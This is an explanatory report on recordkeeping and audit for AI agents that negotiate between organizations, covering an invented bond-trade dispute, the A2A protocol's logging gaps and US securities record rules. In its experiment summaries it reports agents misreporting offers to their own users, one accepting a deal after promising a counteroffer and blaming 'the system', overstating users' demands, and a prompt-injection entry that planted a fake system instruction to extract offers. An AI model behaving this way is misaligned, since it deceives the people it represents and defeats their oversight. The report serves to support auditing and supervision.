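# Recordkeeping and audit rules for AI agents that negotiate across organizations

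## What happens when two organizations' agents negotiate, and what does it leave behind?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and can send messages or take actions on behalf of a principal, which may be a firm, a public body or a person. The organization on the other side of a negotiation is the counterparty. When both sides use agents, the agents exchange messages and offers and sometimes close the deal, possibly without any employee on either side reading the messages. People have always argued afterwards about what a deal included. When agents negotiate, no person took part who could later recall the conversation, so the stored files may be the only evidence.

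Large companies have used negotiating software for several years. In 2022, Walmart used a platform from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have renegotiated one by one (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Maersk and Vodafone also use agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Companies are still working out how much authority to give the software, according to a trade-press article, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

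A buyer may use an agent when the seller does not, though, and public accounts of deals with agents on both sides seem to be rarer. In November 2026, the organizers of AI Journey, a conference in Russia, presented a cross-border deal between a Russian and an Indian agent. Osipov (2026), in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*, reported it as the first of its kind in Russia. Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, the body that oversees US broker-dealers, lists agents that execute trades among the kinds that firms have begun to explore (*Emerging Trend in GenAI*).

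### One bond trade, from instruction to deal

In an invented example, an investment adviser, a firm that manages money for clients, wants to buy a certain corporate bond. A broker-dealer, a firm that buys and sells securities for customers and for itself, has some to sell. Each firm has its agent negotiate the trade, and after 96 messages the adviser's agent buys $20 million face value at 98.40. Traders quote bond prices per 100 of face value, so the adviser owes $19.68 million plus accrued interest, and each 0.01 change in the price would change that total by $2,000.

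The negotiation starts when the principal, here the adviser's portfolio manager, types an instruction to buy up to $20 million today, pay no more than 98.75 and keep that limit private. The adviser's software copies this into the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads first. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the short prompt given to its buyer agents. The prompt lists the product, its retail price and the budget. The agent must get the lowest price it can, refuse any deal over budget, and follow some rules of conduct, such as not revealing the budget unless necessary.

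An agent's prompt may not match its owner's instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which the company's staff traded belongings through agents, the AI model Claude interviewed each owner for less than ten minutes, and the answers shaped the system prompt for that owner's agent. Anything the owner forgot to mention, or the prompt left out, was lost. In the bond trade, the dealer's agent also has a prompt, which includes a line the adviser never sees: sell below 98.65 only in blocks of $20 million or more.

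Then the agents get to work. Before each message the model may produce a reasoning trace, text in which it works toward what to do next and which the counterparty does not see. It also makes tool calls, meaning requests to other software. The adviser's agent looks up recent trades in the bond and the cash in each client account, and each call brings back a result. (Firms often connect tools through the Model Context Protocol, MCP, and agents to one another through Agent2Agent, A2A; both are shared technical standards.)

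The messages can be free text or filled-in forms. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft where an agent can send plain text, an order proposal with items and prices, or a payment that references the proposal being accepted. The server gives each message or payment an identifier. Such forms make it easy to see later who offered what and who accepted, but the qualifications tend to be in the free text.

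In the bond trade, the trouble starts with message 58, in which the dealer's agent writes that it "can do 98.40 in size", traders' term for a large but unspecified amount. In message 83 the same agent allows the adviser to change the quantity until four o'clock. The adviser's agent then sends the portfolio manager a one-line summary for approval: $20 million at 98.40, adjustable until four. The manager approves, the agent accepts, and the final terms list the bond, quantity, price, settlement date and right to adjust.

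At three o'clock a client withdraws money, and the adviser cuts the order to $14 million. The dealer will sell the smaller amount at 98.65, because it believes the 98.40 price depended on a minimum size of $20 million. The adviser answers that nobody agreed to a minimum. The price difference on $14 million is $35,000.

| Material | In the bond trade | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's instruction | The manager's limit of 98.75; the dealer's orders to its own agent | Each side, its own only |
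| System prompt | The dealer's rule about $20 million blocks | Each side, its own only |
| Reasoning trace | How the adviser's agent took the words "in size" | Each side, its own only, if it keeps them |
| Tool calls and results | Recent prices, client cash | Each side, its own only |
| Messages sent and received | All 96, including 58 and 83 | Both sides |
| Approval | The one-line summary and the manager's yes | The adviser |
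| Final terms | Bond, quantity, price, date, right to adjust | Both sides |

Both firms can read message 58, but it does not settle the matter. Each firm also holds text that might help and that the other cannot see. The dealer's system prompt would show that the dealer had a minimum in mind, though not that its agent ever told anyone. The adviser's reasoning trace might show that its agent understood that the price was for a block of $20 million. That would count against the adviser, but the dealer has no way of knowing whether such a passage exists. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses the same separation in its test of agents' loyalty, where the counterparty never sees the facts, limits and instructions that the principal gives its agent.

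A second wall, which is easier to overlook, separates the user from the agents' conversation. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) set up negotiations in which a user talks to the agent over a private channel but cannot see the channel the two agents share. The portfolio manager is in the same position, and approved a summary that did not include the words "in size".

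This kind of omission is plausible. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that current agents fail to include contingencies in their contracts, even though they are free to write any they like in ordinary language. The agents also broke contracts when doing so benefited them.

A single line of text can be part of a log, a communication and a record at the same time. A log is a time-ordered file of events that software writes as they happen. The dealer's log might contain the time message 58 was sent, 10:42:07, and its length in bytes, but not its content. A communication is what passes from one party to another, here the words about 98.40. A record is information, in any form, that a law, a rule or a contract requires someone to keep. The reasoning trace stays inside the firm, so it is not a communication to the counterparty. It may stay in a log for a month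 because an engineer chose that setting, but whether it is also a record is a legal question that doesn't depend on the engineer's choice.

### How agents go wrong when they bargain

Experiments with agents on both sides give some idea of how often the stored material would matter. Zhu and colleagues had nine models haggle over real products (electronics, vehicles and houses), with each model playing buyer and seller against every other. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the seller's wholesale cost, where no acceptable deal exists and the agents should walk away. Buyers exceeded their budgets at rates between 0.36 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 11.76 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Sellers went below cost at rates between 0.31 and 7.91 percent. These models are old, so the rates should not be applied to current ones. The difficulty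 of detecting the error still applies, because the budget was in the buyer's prompt and someone with only a perfect transcript of the messages would see an ordinary sale.

Newer models make a different mistake that is arguably worse for anyone who relies on human approval. Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games with eight recent models. In their main setting, one side had a user, played by another model, who could answer questions and had to consent to the final deal. In about 13 percent of those games, the agent misreported the state of the bargaining to its own user, for instance by reporting an offer of $52 when the counterparty had offered $48. The rate ranged from 1.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

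The same agents overstated their users' wishes to the counterparty. With a user present, the share of games in which an agent presented a soft preference as a fixed demand rose from about 3 to 17 percent. In the bond trade, a dealer might prefer a large block and its agent might turn that into a condition, or the reverse. The exact figures deserve some caution, because a language model did both the role-playing and the judging, and real portfolio managers may behave differently from simulated users. But Pan and colleagues found practically no correlation between this misbehavior and the payout, so an auditor who checks only the final price would miss it. To catch it, the auditor would need to compare the private channel with the shared one, which requires the firm to keep both.

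Uneven outcomes are harder still to notice. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees for Project Deal, gave each $100, and let their agents buy and sell real possessions with no human sign-off. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then met to exchange the goods. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for study. In two of the four markets, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer both times. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 for the stronger model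 and 4.06 for the weaker, on a scale where 4 is even-handed.

The bike's owner could learn of the missing $27 only because Anthropic had run the market four times. A firm negotiates each deal only once, but it can still compare many deals over time if it recorded which model and version handled each one.

Zhu and colleagues had found similar gaps. In the worst pairing of a weak seller and a strong buyer, sellers took in 14 percent less. But the average sale was above $1.4 million, so the 14 percent must mostly reflect the house sales.

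Vaccaro and colleagues invited people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The published version of the study counts over 180,000 negotiations. One entry, named Inject+Voss, sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list their offers from opening to final. MIT Sloan reports that the message assured them Inject+Voss would not see the answers. This is prompt injection, the planting of commands in text that another model will read, and Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other entry. The attack is visible in the full messages, but a summary of the negotiation or a log of only offers and prices would omit it.

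In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases and almost never accepted the third. Response speed gave a 10 to 30 times greater advantage than quality. Finding out afterwards why a supplier lost would therefore require the arrival time of every proposal, including the rejected ones.

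### What the records are for

Settling disputes is the most obvious purpose of keeping records, and it requires the least. It takes the messages in order, the final terms, and preferably a copy from each side to compare. In the bond trade, both firms would have these records unless one had already deleted its copy at the end of its retention period, but they would still disagree about two words in message 58.

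To supervise an agent, an organization needs records that the counterparty never had. Ruppert warns that agents may act beyond the scope and authority a user intended, and the only way to check is to compare the instruction, the prompt and the approval with what the agent did. The timing of each instruction also matters. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (Liu, 2026) has a separate category for deals that satisfy the principal's original limit but not the updated one. Suppose the portfolio manager had lowered the limit to 98.30 at noon and the agent had bought at 98.40 an hour later. The trade would appear to comply if the adviser's files held only the morning's instruction. If they held only the latest instruction, with no time on it, nobody could tell whether the agent ignored the change or closed the deal before it came.

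A single negotiation is seldom enough to detect misconduct. A false deadline, a planted command or a worse price for a certain client may each pass for bad luck when seen once. The pattern shows up when a compliance officer or regulator can search thousands of exchanges. Such a search can also reveal misconduct by people, since an employee who wants an agent to mislead customers only has to write that into its prompt.

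Reconstructing a failure requires the most records. Ruppert notes that agents' multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. Suppose the adviser's agent agreed to 98.40 because its pricing tool had returned the previous day's quotes, when the bond was trading at 97.90. All 96 messages would look like competent bargaining. The mistake would cost the clients $100,000 on the original order, but it would appear only in the result of one tool call on the adviser's side, if that result was saved.

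## What do agent protocols record, and what do they leave out?

The two firms in the bond trade need a message format that both their systems can read, and an agent protocol such as Agent2Agent (A2A) supplies one. The protocol's design also determines, mostly as a side effect, which facts are included in a message. Each firm has to save everything else itself.

Google published A2A as an open protocol in April 2025. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide on the website of the project's current host, dates the version 1.0 freeze to March 12, 2026, and Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes that version as the first stable one. A minor revision, 1.0.1, followed in May. In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, according to Axios's *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). More than 150 organizations supported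 A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), though a company can support a standard without running much of its business on it.

### One offer and one counteroffer under A2A

The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. This suits two negotiating firms, since neither wants the other to see its price limit. It also means that only the messages and final terms of the bond trade pass through the protocol, so each firm must record everything else with its own software.

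Before sending its first message, the adviser's agent downloads the dealer's agent card, a file at a fixed address on the dealer's website that describes the agent, its skills and how to log in. The dealer may sign the card cryptographically, which lets the adviser check that nobody has altered it. Ghumare points out that the adviser still has to decide whether to do business with whoever holds the signing key. The dealer can replace the card at any time, so an adviser that wants to prove later what the dealer's agent offered to do should save the version it read.

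The adviser's agent then sends an opening message, and the dealer's agent creates a task, the protocol's unit of work, with a unique identifier. A task is always in one of nine states: submitted, working, paused for more input, paused for authorization, completed, failed, canceled, rejected or unknown. A context identifier groups related tasks and messages into one conversation. The dealer's agent returns the task's result, such as a document or a block of data, as an artifact.

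All this fits delegated work, where one agent asks and another delivers, better than it fits bargaining. Still, a negotiation can run on it. Suppose that in message 57 the adviser's agent bids 98.25, and the dealer's agent answers with the disputed message 58. The field lists published by the A2A Project would produce roughly this:

| Field | Message 57, the adviser's bid | Message 58, the dealer's answer |
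|---|---|---|
| Message identifier | The adviser's agent creates it | The dealer's agent creates it |
| Task and context identifiers | Those of this negotiation | The same |
| Role | "User" | "Agent" |
| Parts (the content) | "Bid 98.25 for 20 million" | "We can do 98.40 in size" |
| Time | No such field | 10:42:07, in the task's status, if the dealer's software fills it in |
| State of the task afterwards | Working | Input required |

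The role "user" means only that the message went from the agent that opened the exchange to the one that answers, but someone who opens the file five years later could well think that the portfolio manager typed message 57.

Time is a bigger problem because messages have no field for it. The task's status has an optional one, so the dealer's answer may have a time while the adviser's bid has none. If the order of two crossing messages mattered, the firms would have to compare their own clocks.

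A2A also has no field for a price, a quantity or a minimum size, and nothing in it marks a message as a binding offer or an acceptance. Messages can hold structured data, so the two firms could agree on a form with a box for the minimum, but A2A does not define one and free text is equally valid. With such a form, the dealer's agent would have had to enter $20 million in message 58 or leave the box empty, and the $35,000 dispute would probably never have started. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an article by AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, describes the same problem for security rules. Neither a task nor a message has a field that names the work, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text.

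When the agents agree, the dealer's agent puts the final terms into an artifact and marks the task as completed. A completed task accepts no further messages, so when the adviser wants to cut the order to $14 million at three o'clock, its agent has to open a new task. The specification recommends that the new message list the old task's identifier, but that field is optional too. Without it, only the shared context identifier would connect the change to the deal, and only if the adviser's software reused that identifier.

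### What A2A requires and what it only recommends

The specification distinguishes between what software must do and what it should do. Software must encrypt connections in real use. The answering agent must authenticate every request and check that the caller may see the task it asks about. Messages and tasks must have identifiers, and a live stream of updates must deliver events in the order they happened. These requirements help a recordkeeper because both firms can at least refer to message 58 by the same identifier.

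None of the protocols requires anyone to keep message 58. A task has a history field, but the dealer's agent decides which messages go into it. If the adviser's connection dropped at 10:42 and came back a minute later, its agent might never receive the words "in size" and might not find them in the history either. Under the specification, messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information", and a calling agent must not count on a complete history unless the two sides have agreed on that separately. The dealer's system may also purge the task after completion. Ghumare notes that the standard software kit keeps tasks in the computer's memory by default, so they are lost when the program restarts, and calls this "wrong for anything a customer touches".

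Most of A2A's logging provisions are recommendations. Agents should log failed logins and refused requests, provide audit trails for sensitive operations and have "appropriate data retention policies". Version 1.0 still refers to the A2A Project's 2025 guidance, *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, which goes further. It advises detailed logging on both sides and an audit trail for significant events, such as the creation of a task or a critical change in its state.

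It also recommends trace identifiers, codes that stay the same while a request passes through several systems, so that engineers can later put the records in order. If both firms logged the identifier, an investigator could match the dealer's entry for message 58 with the adviser's. But the identifier and the credentials that show who is calling are sent in the HTTP headers, technical lines that accompany a web request but are not part of its content. A firm that archives only the text of its agents' messages, as it might with emails, will lose both.

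A firm would do better to save the account name behind each credential next to the message than to save the full headers, because the specification forbids credentials and personal data in logs unless they are required there and properly protected.

This prohibition, one of the few firm rules about logs in A2A, limits what they may contain. The recommendations also favor minimal logging of personal information and a way for users to request deletion. These make sense for privacy, but an engineer who followed them and knew nothing of securities law could reasonably set the system to erase every negotiation after a month.

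Four things that matter for records are missing altogether:

- A retention period, meaning the time for which someone must keep a record. "Appropriate" is all the specification offers.
- Any support for a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting material because someone expects a lawsuit or investigation. None of the protocol's eleven operations lets one firm ask the other to preserve a task.
- Proof of receipt. When the dealer's agent sends an update to an address that the adviser registered, the adviser's system must answer with a success code. The code has no signature, and the dealer's agent may stop trying after repeated failures. A signed receipt would be much better evidence.
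- The human behind a request. The caller's login may identify a person, a piece of software or both, and A2A has no field in which to name the portfolio manager.

### Tools and payments

MCP covers a different part of the bond trade, connecting the adviser's agent to the price feed and the client accounts. AGNTCY notes that an MCP request contains the name of the tool. This makes MCP calls easier to search than A2A messages, so a compliance officer can pull up every use of the pricing tool. An optional extension gives long-running calls a durable task identifier, but only if both ends have opted in.

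But nothing automatically connects a faulty lookup, such as one that returned yesterday's quotes, with the message that relied on it. Builders already complain that each layer has its own monitoring, and Ghumare advises them to file events under the A2A task and context identifiers from the start. For the adviser, this would mean recording the negotiation's identifier with each price lookup. Doing so at the time takes almost no effort, whereas someone trying to connect the records two years later would have to match timestamps by hand.

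Payment protocols such as AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, address whether a buyer authorized a purchase. They rely on mandates, which are cryptographically signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. These protocols run alongside A2A but are not part of it. A mandate for the bond trade might permit the adviser's agent to buy up to $20 million at no more than 98.75. The mandate would be strong evidence of the agent's authority, which A2A messages don't provide. But a dealer who saw it before the deal closed would learn the manager's price limit, so during the negotiation the agent would have to withhold the mandate or show a version without the price.

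| | A2A 1.0 | MCP | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it connects | Two organizations' agents | An agent and its tools | A buyer's permission and a payment |
| Example from the bond trade | Message 58, the final terms | The lookup of recent prices | Permission to buy up to $20 million |
| Does it name the operation? | Only in the content or an extension | Yes, the tool's name | Yes, the purchase |
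| Does it show who authorized the operation? | Only through the login, if at all | Only through the login, if at all | Yes, through the signature |
| What a reader would still lack | The reasons for an offer | The agents' messages | The bargaining |

### A year-old protocol in production

There is still little experience of agent protocols in real use. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, August 2026), by an engineer at the data company Eon, describes an assistant that answers employees' questions about their company's data and passes some of those questions to specialist agents through A2A. The team found that the protocol carried neither the identity of the person who asked nor enough information about where an answer came from (its provenance) for a second person to check it.

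The remote agent needed to know who was asking because different teams and regions may define "active customer" differently, but it saw only a service account. Eon's engineers worked around this by putting the user's name in the context identifier, from which the remote agent then extracted it. This works when one company runs both agents. Version 1.0 advises against sending a self-generated context identifier to a system unless the sender understands how that system will process it, so the adviser could hardly use this workaround with the dealer.

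Schifter illustrates the provenance problem with the answer "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week". A reader can't tell which tables the number came from, how fresh they were or what counted as success. Eon therefore wrote an extension that sends the database query, the definitions, the age of each source and any caveats along with the text. If this extra data is broken or in an unfamiliar format, Eon's software silently drops it and shows the answer anyway. That is sensible for a chat assistant, but in a recordkeeping system it would create gaps that nobody notices until they need the file. Recordkeeping software should raise an alarm instead.

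Some errors from the remote agent arrived as empty events, which the software discarded, and the assistant answered from whatever information it already had. Someone reading a log of only the answers would not see that anything had gone wrong. Long conversations also eventually overflowed the remote agent's memory, and Eon fixed this by starting a new conversation under a changed context identifier. A firm that searched its files by a single context identifier would then find only part of a long negotiation.

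This is one company's experience with version 0.3, and Schifter would choose A2A again, but the two main gaps remain in version 1.0. Between competitors, those gaps need different treatment. Eon wanted its agents to explain their answers to each other, but a dealer doesn't want to tell the adviser how it arrived at 98.40, and nobody should expect a protocol to make it do so. That provenance belongs in the dealer's own files. The counterparty does, however, need to know who stands behind an offer, and it can't reconstruct that later from its own records.

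### Adding identity and delegation

Several groups are building layers that would supply this. AGNTCY issues agent badges, which are signed credentials that contain the agent card and show which organization published the agent. The adviser could check the dealer's badge even if the two firms had never dealt with each other, and could keep it with the record of the trade. But the badge doesn't establish that the agent is authorized to sell $20 million of bonds this morning.

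AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority from authority for a single task. In its current software, an administrator sets standing authority by listing the tools an agent may use and marking those that need a person's approval. Authority for a single task would be a signed object that links the agent's identity, the task identifier and the permitted action, and then expires. AGNTCY has published an example but does not yet issue these objects.

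The object could fit into A2A at the point where an agent pauses a task to ask for authorization. An agent that receives the request can pass it to the agent it is working for, and so on up the chain until the request reaches a person. The specification doesn't define what the person's answer covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, and the pause itself doesn't authorize anything. AGNTCY lists three missing pieces: a way to declare the intended operation in a message, a link between a person's approval and the paused task, and a format for the authorization.

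With all of these in place, the adviser's files would contain a signed permission to buy this bond, issued for this task. That would be better than a stored "yes" under a one-line summary, but it would still not show whether the manager knew about "in size". Similarly, AGNTCY concedes that the goal a person originally delegated is free-form text and that no software further down the chain can check an action against it.

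Engineers at Lancaster University, the BBC and Huawei made a second proposal in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026). It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The framework would form a common layer of trust beneath A2A or any other agent protocol. When an agent acts for someone else, its credentials would have to identify the agent and the principal separately. If a request passed through several agents, the last one would have to be able to identify who started it, which agents handled it and what limits applied.

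The draft goes well beyond A2A on logs. Firms would have to log security-relevant events, including decisions to grant or refuse access, and each entry would need:

- the time, with its time zone
- the identity of the agent and, where there is one, the principal
- the chain of agents through which the request came
- the operation or resource
- the decision and the policy behind it.

The draft also recommends that the logs make tampering evident. An entry for message 58 could show that the dealer's agent, acting for the dealer, successfully contacted the adviser's agent at 10:42:07. The draft's list of what to log does not include the message's wording, such as "in size." These security logs help to establish who acted and under what authority, and a firm would have to keep the conversation separately.

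No one is required to follow the draft. Three engineers submitted it as individuals, not through an IETF working group, and that version expired on September 16, 2026, after the usual six months. It is best read as a list of what they thought existing protocols lacked.

### Should a protocol set record rules at all?

A2A's designers do not argue at length for leaving record rules to others, but their principles support doing so. They wanted a simple protocol that reuses existing web standards and treats an agent like any other business application. According to the A2A Project, a company already has systems for logging, monitoring and access, and should not need new ones for agents. Laws also differ, and the same protocol may carry a request for nearby restaurants, a hospital's query and a $20 million bond trade. Any single retention period would be unsuitable for at least two of them. An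 industry that needs more rules can write an extension without burdening everyone else.

The argument seems right for retention periods and legal holds. A retention rule in a technical standard would not be legally binding, and it would be out of date as soon as a regulator changed the law. Legal holds depend on lawsuits that can't be predicted when a protocol is written. Each firm can handle both alone, using its own copy of the records.

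The argument is much weaker for facts that have to cross between the firms. The adviser can decide to keep message 58 for six years, but it can't make the dealer's agent put a time on it, name the person or desk that authorized the offer, or sign a receipt for the reply. The comparison with other business software counts against the designers here, because the email standard requires every message to carry a date and a sender's address, and an A2A message has neither. People can forge both in an email, but whichever firm keeps it still has a record of the date and address given.

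Extensions could technically solve this too. A regulated firm could require one on its agent card, and its agent would then return an error to any caller that did not support it. But if the extension is optional, an agent that doesn't recognize it ignores it without returning an error. Schifter also found that there is no registry for looking up what an extension means. If every dealer invented its own fields for time, authority and receipt, each adviser would have to support dozens of them. AGNTCY, which has identity tools to promote, argues for defining the authorization fields once and in the open, and the same reasoning applies to record fields.

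Adding required fields to A2A itself would disrupt developers again, since version 1.0 already broke software written for version 0.3. A shared extension for business records would avoid that. It could contain just a time for each message, the principal and the person or desk behind the message, a marker for offers and acceptances, and a receipt. Without such an extension, the adviser and the dealer would have to write these points into their trading agreement before their agents exchange any messages, along with a promise that neither side's system will drop messages from the history.

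## Do securities record rules cover messages between agents?

US law requires the adviser and the dealer to keep certain messages, regardless of their trading agreement. The dealer has to follow Rule 17a-4 under the Securities Exchange Act, and the adviser has to follow Rule 204-2 under the Investment Advisers Act. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote both rules decades before AI agents existed, and neither mentions them. On a plain reading, the rules cover message 58 and nearly all of the other 95. The law is much less clear about text that never leaves either firm, such as prompts and reasoning traces. The securities industry has asked the SEC for a change that would exempt the messages themselves.

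### The dealer's rule

Rule 17a-4(b)(4) requires a broker-dealer to keep "Originals of all communications received and copies of all communications sent", according to *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. This includes "inter-office memoranda and communications" and any approvals of a communication, as long as they relate to the firm's "business as such".

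The rule has no general definition of "communications" and specifies only that the term includes sales scripts and certain recorded phone calls. FINRA's *Books and Records* gives emails, instant messages, texts, chats and interactive blogs as examples, and applies the duty to firms whose staff do business on a third party's channel. According to the law firm Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026), the SEC said in 2001 that a message's content and audience determine whether a firm must keep it, and that this applies equally to paper and electronic messages. Message 58 is a price quote to a customer, which the dealer would clearly have to keep if a trader had typed it into a chat window.

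The rule treats the "member, broker or dealer", meaning the firm, as the sender or recipient of a message. It doesn't require that an employee wrote the message. The requirement to keep "originals" may be harder to meet. Some agent systems replace a long conversation with a summary when it no longer fits in the model's context window, and a dealer that saved only the summary would no longer have the original of the adviser's bid in message 57. The two firms' files can also differ without either firm breaking the rules. Since A2A doesn't guarantee delivery, the dealer might keep a copy of a message it sent that the adviser never received.

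The phrase "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961, and Sidley notes that the SEC has never defined it. A $20 million bond sale clearly qualifies for a firm that buys and sells securities. It is less clear whether messages qualify when two agents are only testing their connection or agreeing on a data format.

A dealer's lawyer could also argue from paragraph (b)(11) of the same rule that (b)(4) doesn't cover automated messages, but this argument looks weak. Paragraph (b)(11) covers certain notices that a firm sends through its trading system "or other automated means", which might suggest that the SEC mentions automated messages when it wants firms to keep them. But those are notices to the users of a trading system, about matters such as its opening hours, and (b)(4) applies to "all communications".

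### The adviser's rule

Paragraph (a)(7) of Rule 204-2 is narrower. Under eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, an adviser must keep the "written communications" it sends and receives if they relate to one of four subjects:

- recommendations and advice, whether given or only proposed
- the receipt, payment or delivery of funds or securities
- the placing or execution of an order to buy or sell a security
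- the performance of accounts, portfolios or recommendations.

Message 58 relates to placing an order, so the adviser must keep it too. The duties would differ if, in message 12, the dealer's agent had mentioned a new trading desk and asked whether the adviser's staff would like to meet its manager. The dealer would have to keep that message because finding customers is part of its business, but the adviser probably would not, because an invitation is not about any of the four subjects. In practice, the adviser would probably keep all 96 messages rather than remove one.

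The difference matters more for messages inside each firm. The adviser's paragraph doesn't mention inter-office communications or approvals. The agent's one-line summary to the portfolio manager and the manager's yes both stayed within the adviser, so the best evidence of whether the manager knew about "in size" may fall outside the communications rule. If the dealer's agent had sent a similar summary to one of the dealer's traders for approval, the dealer would have strong reasons under its rule to keep both the summary and the answer.

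Paragraph (a)(3) makes up for part of this. It requires a memorandum of each order, with its terms, any modification or cancellation, the account, the date and the broker, so the cut to $14 million at three o'clock would presumably need an entry. The memorandum must also identify the person who recommended the trade and the person who placed the order. Here the adviser would probably name the portfolio manager, who approved the trade without seeing message 58. If the agent had been free to close the deal without approval, it's not obvious whom the adviser should name.

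Both firms must also keep written agreements that relate to their business, which should cover the final terms.

### Is a prompt a communication?

*AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) explains that neither the SEC nor FINRA has said whether a prompt or a model's answer is a record. *AI Prompts and Responses* (Diamond and Sheridan) gives the example of a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervisory procedure. The firm adopts the procedure, which turns out to lack key elements. FINRA asks who wrote it, but the officer has not kept the prompts or the answers.

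Diamond and Sheridan see good arguments that the rule doesn't cover the officer's prompts. A communication normally passes from one person to another, while a prompt is a command to software, like a search in a research database or a calculation in a spreadsheet, which firms don't usually keep as communications. A compliance procedure is also arguably not part of the "business as such", though a federal court rejected a similar argument about text messages in *SEC v. Arete* in February 2026. Because the rule specifically names inter-office memoranda, it might also exclude other writing that no second person receives.

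They also find good arguments on the other side. A prompt to a public AI service goes to another company, whose employees maintain the system and sometimes look at what users type. The exchange reads like a conversation, and FINRA already treats a chatbot's messages to investors as the firm's communications. Finally, an investigator could use the prompts to see how the firm arrived at its procedure, and staff who could delete them could hide their shortcuts.

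The argument about the AI company's employees seems the weakest of these, because it makes the duty depend on where the model runs. A dealer running a model on its own servers would escape a duty that a competitor using the same model through a cloud service would have. The argument would matter more to the adviser, because the adviser's rule covers only what it sends and receives, and this reading would turn a prompt about an order into a message to an outside company.

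Investigators have reason to want prompts, but many useful documents are not communications. The comparison with a search becomes less convincing, though, as the software takes over more of an employee's job. The bank BNY has 134 "digital employees" with their own logins, nicknames and human managers, according to Saurack. When one of them sends a colleague a note about a trade, the note seems more like a message from an employee than a search result.

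The search argument is even weaker when the message goes to another firm's agent. A search returns an answer to the person who asked, but Message 58 went to a customer with opposing interests, whose agent then bought $20 million of bonds. The other objections don't help the dealer either, because selling bonds is its business and the message left the office.

The SEC or a court would probably reject the remaining argument, that a communication needs a person at each end, but the question is still open. Everyday usage gives the argument some support, and FINRA's position on chatbots doesn't refute it, because a human investor reads what the chatbot writes. But accepting it would have absurd results. The dealer would have to keep message 58 if someone at the adviser was watching the screen, and could delete it if no one was. A firm could also avoid the rule by replacing its traders with agents.

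None of this settles which internal text each firm must keep. If the dealer's head trader had emailed a colleague the rule about $20 million blocks, the email would be an inter-office communication. A system prompt containing the same rule serves the same purpose, and a careful dealer would keep it. The case for keeping a reasoning trace as a communication is weaker because the agent doesn't send it to anyone, so it resembles a trader's scratch pad. The case is weaker still for a request to the pricing tool, which resembles an ordinary search, even though the request might contain the error that explains the trade.

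### What FINRA has told firms

In *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral and applies them to generative AI as it would to any other tool. Its advertising guidance, which Diamond and Sheridan quote, holds a firm responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI system generated them. The dealer is therefore responsible for a misleading offer even if its agent wrote it, and the agent's authorship probably doesn't excuse the dealer from keeping a record of the offer either.

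FINRA suggests that firms might monitor models by storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people check the results. It lists auditability among the risks particular to agents. Firms that develop agents may want to consider how to track the agents' actions and decisions, what data the agents can reach, and where a person should step in.

All of this would help to reconstruct the bond trade, but FINRA words it as advice. Ruppert's later article on agents also includes a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. Neither text discusses negotiation between two firms' agents. A dealer would therefore be ignoring a suggestion if it deleted its prompt logs, though deleting message 58 would very likely break Rule 17a-4.

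Saurack reports that firms are moving toward treating AI interactions as records anyway, on their lawyers' advice, and that FINRA has told them to expect more guidance and eventually rules. Diamond and Sheridan think a risk-averse firm should restrict its staff to approved AI services that save prompts and answers. They consider large SEC fines over unsaved prompts unlikely under the current leadership, but warn that a later administration might be stricter. Firms therefore have a good reason to save prompts now, because they can't recreate deleted ones if the policy changes.

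### SIFMA's proposed definition

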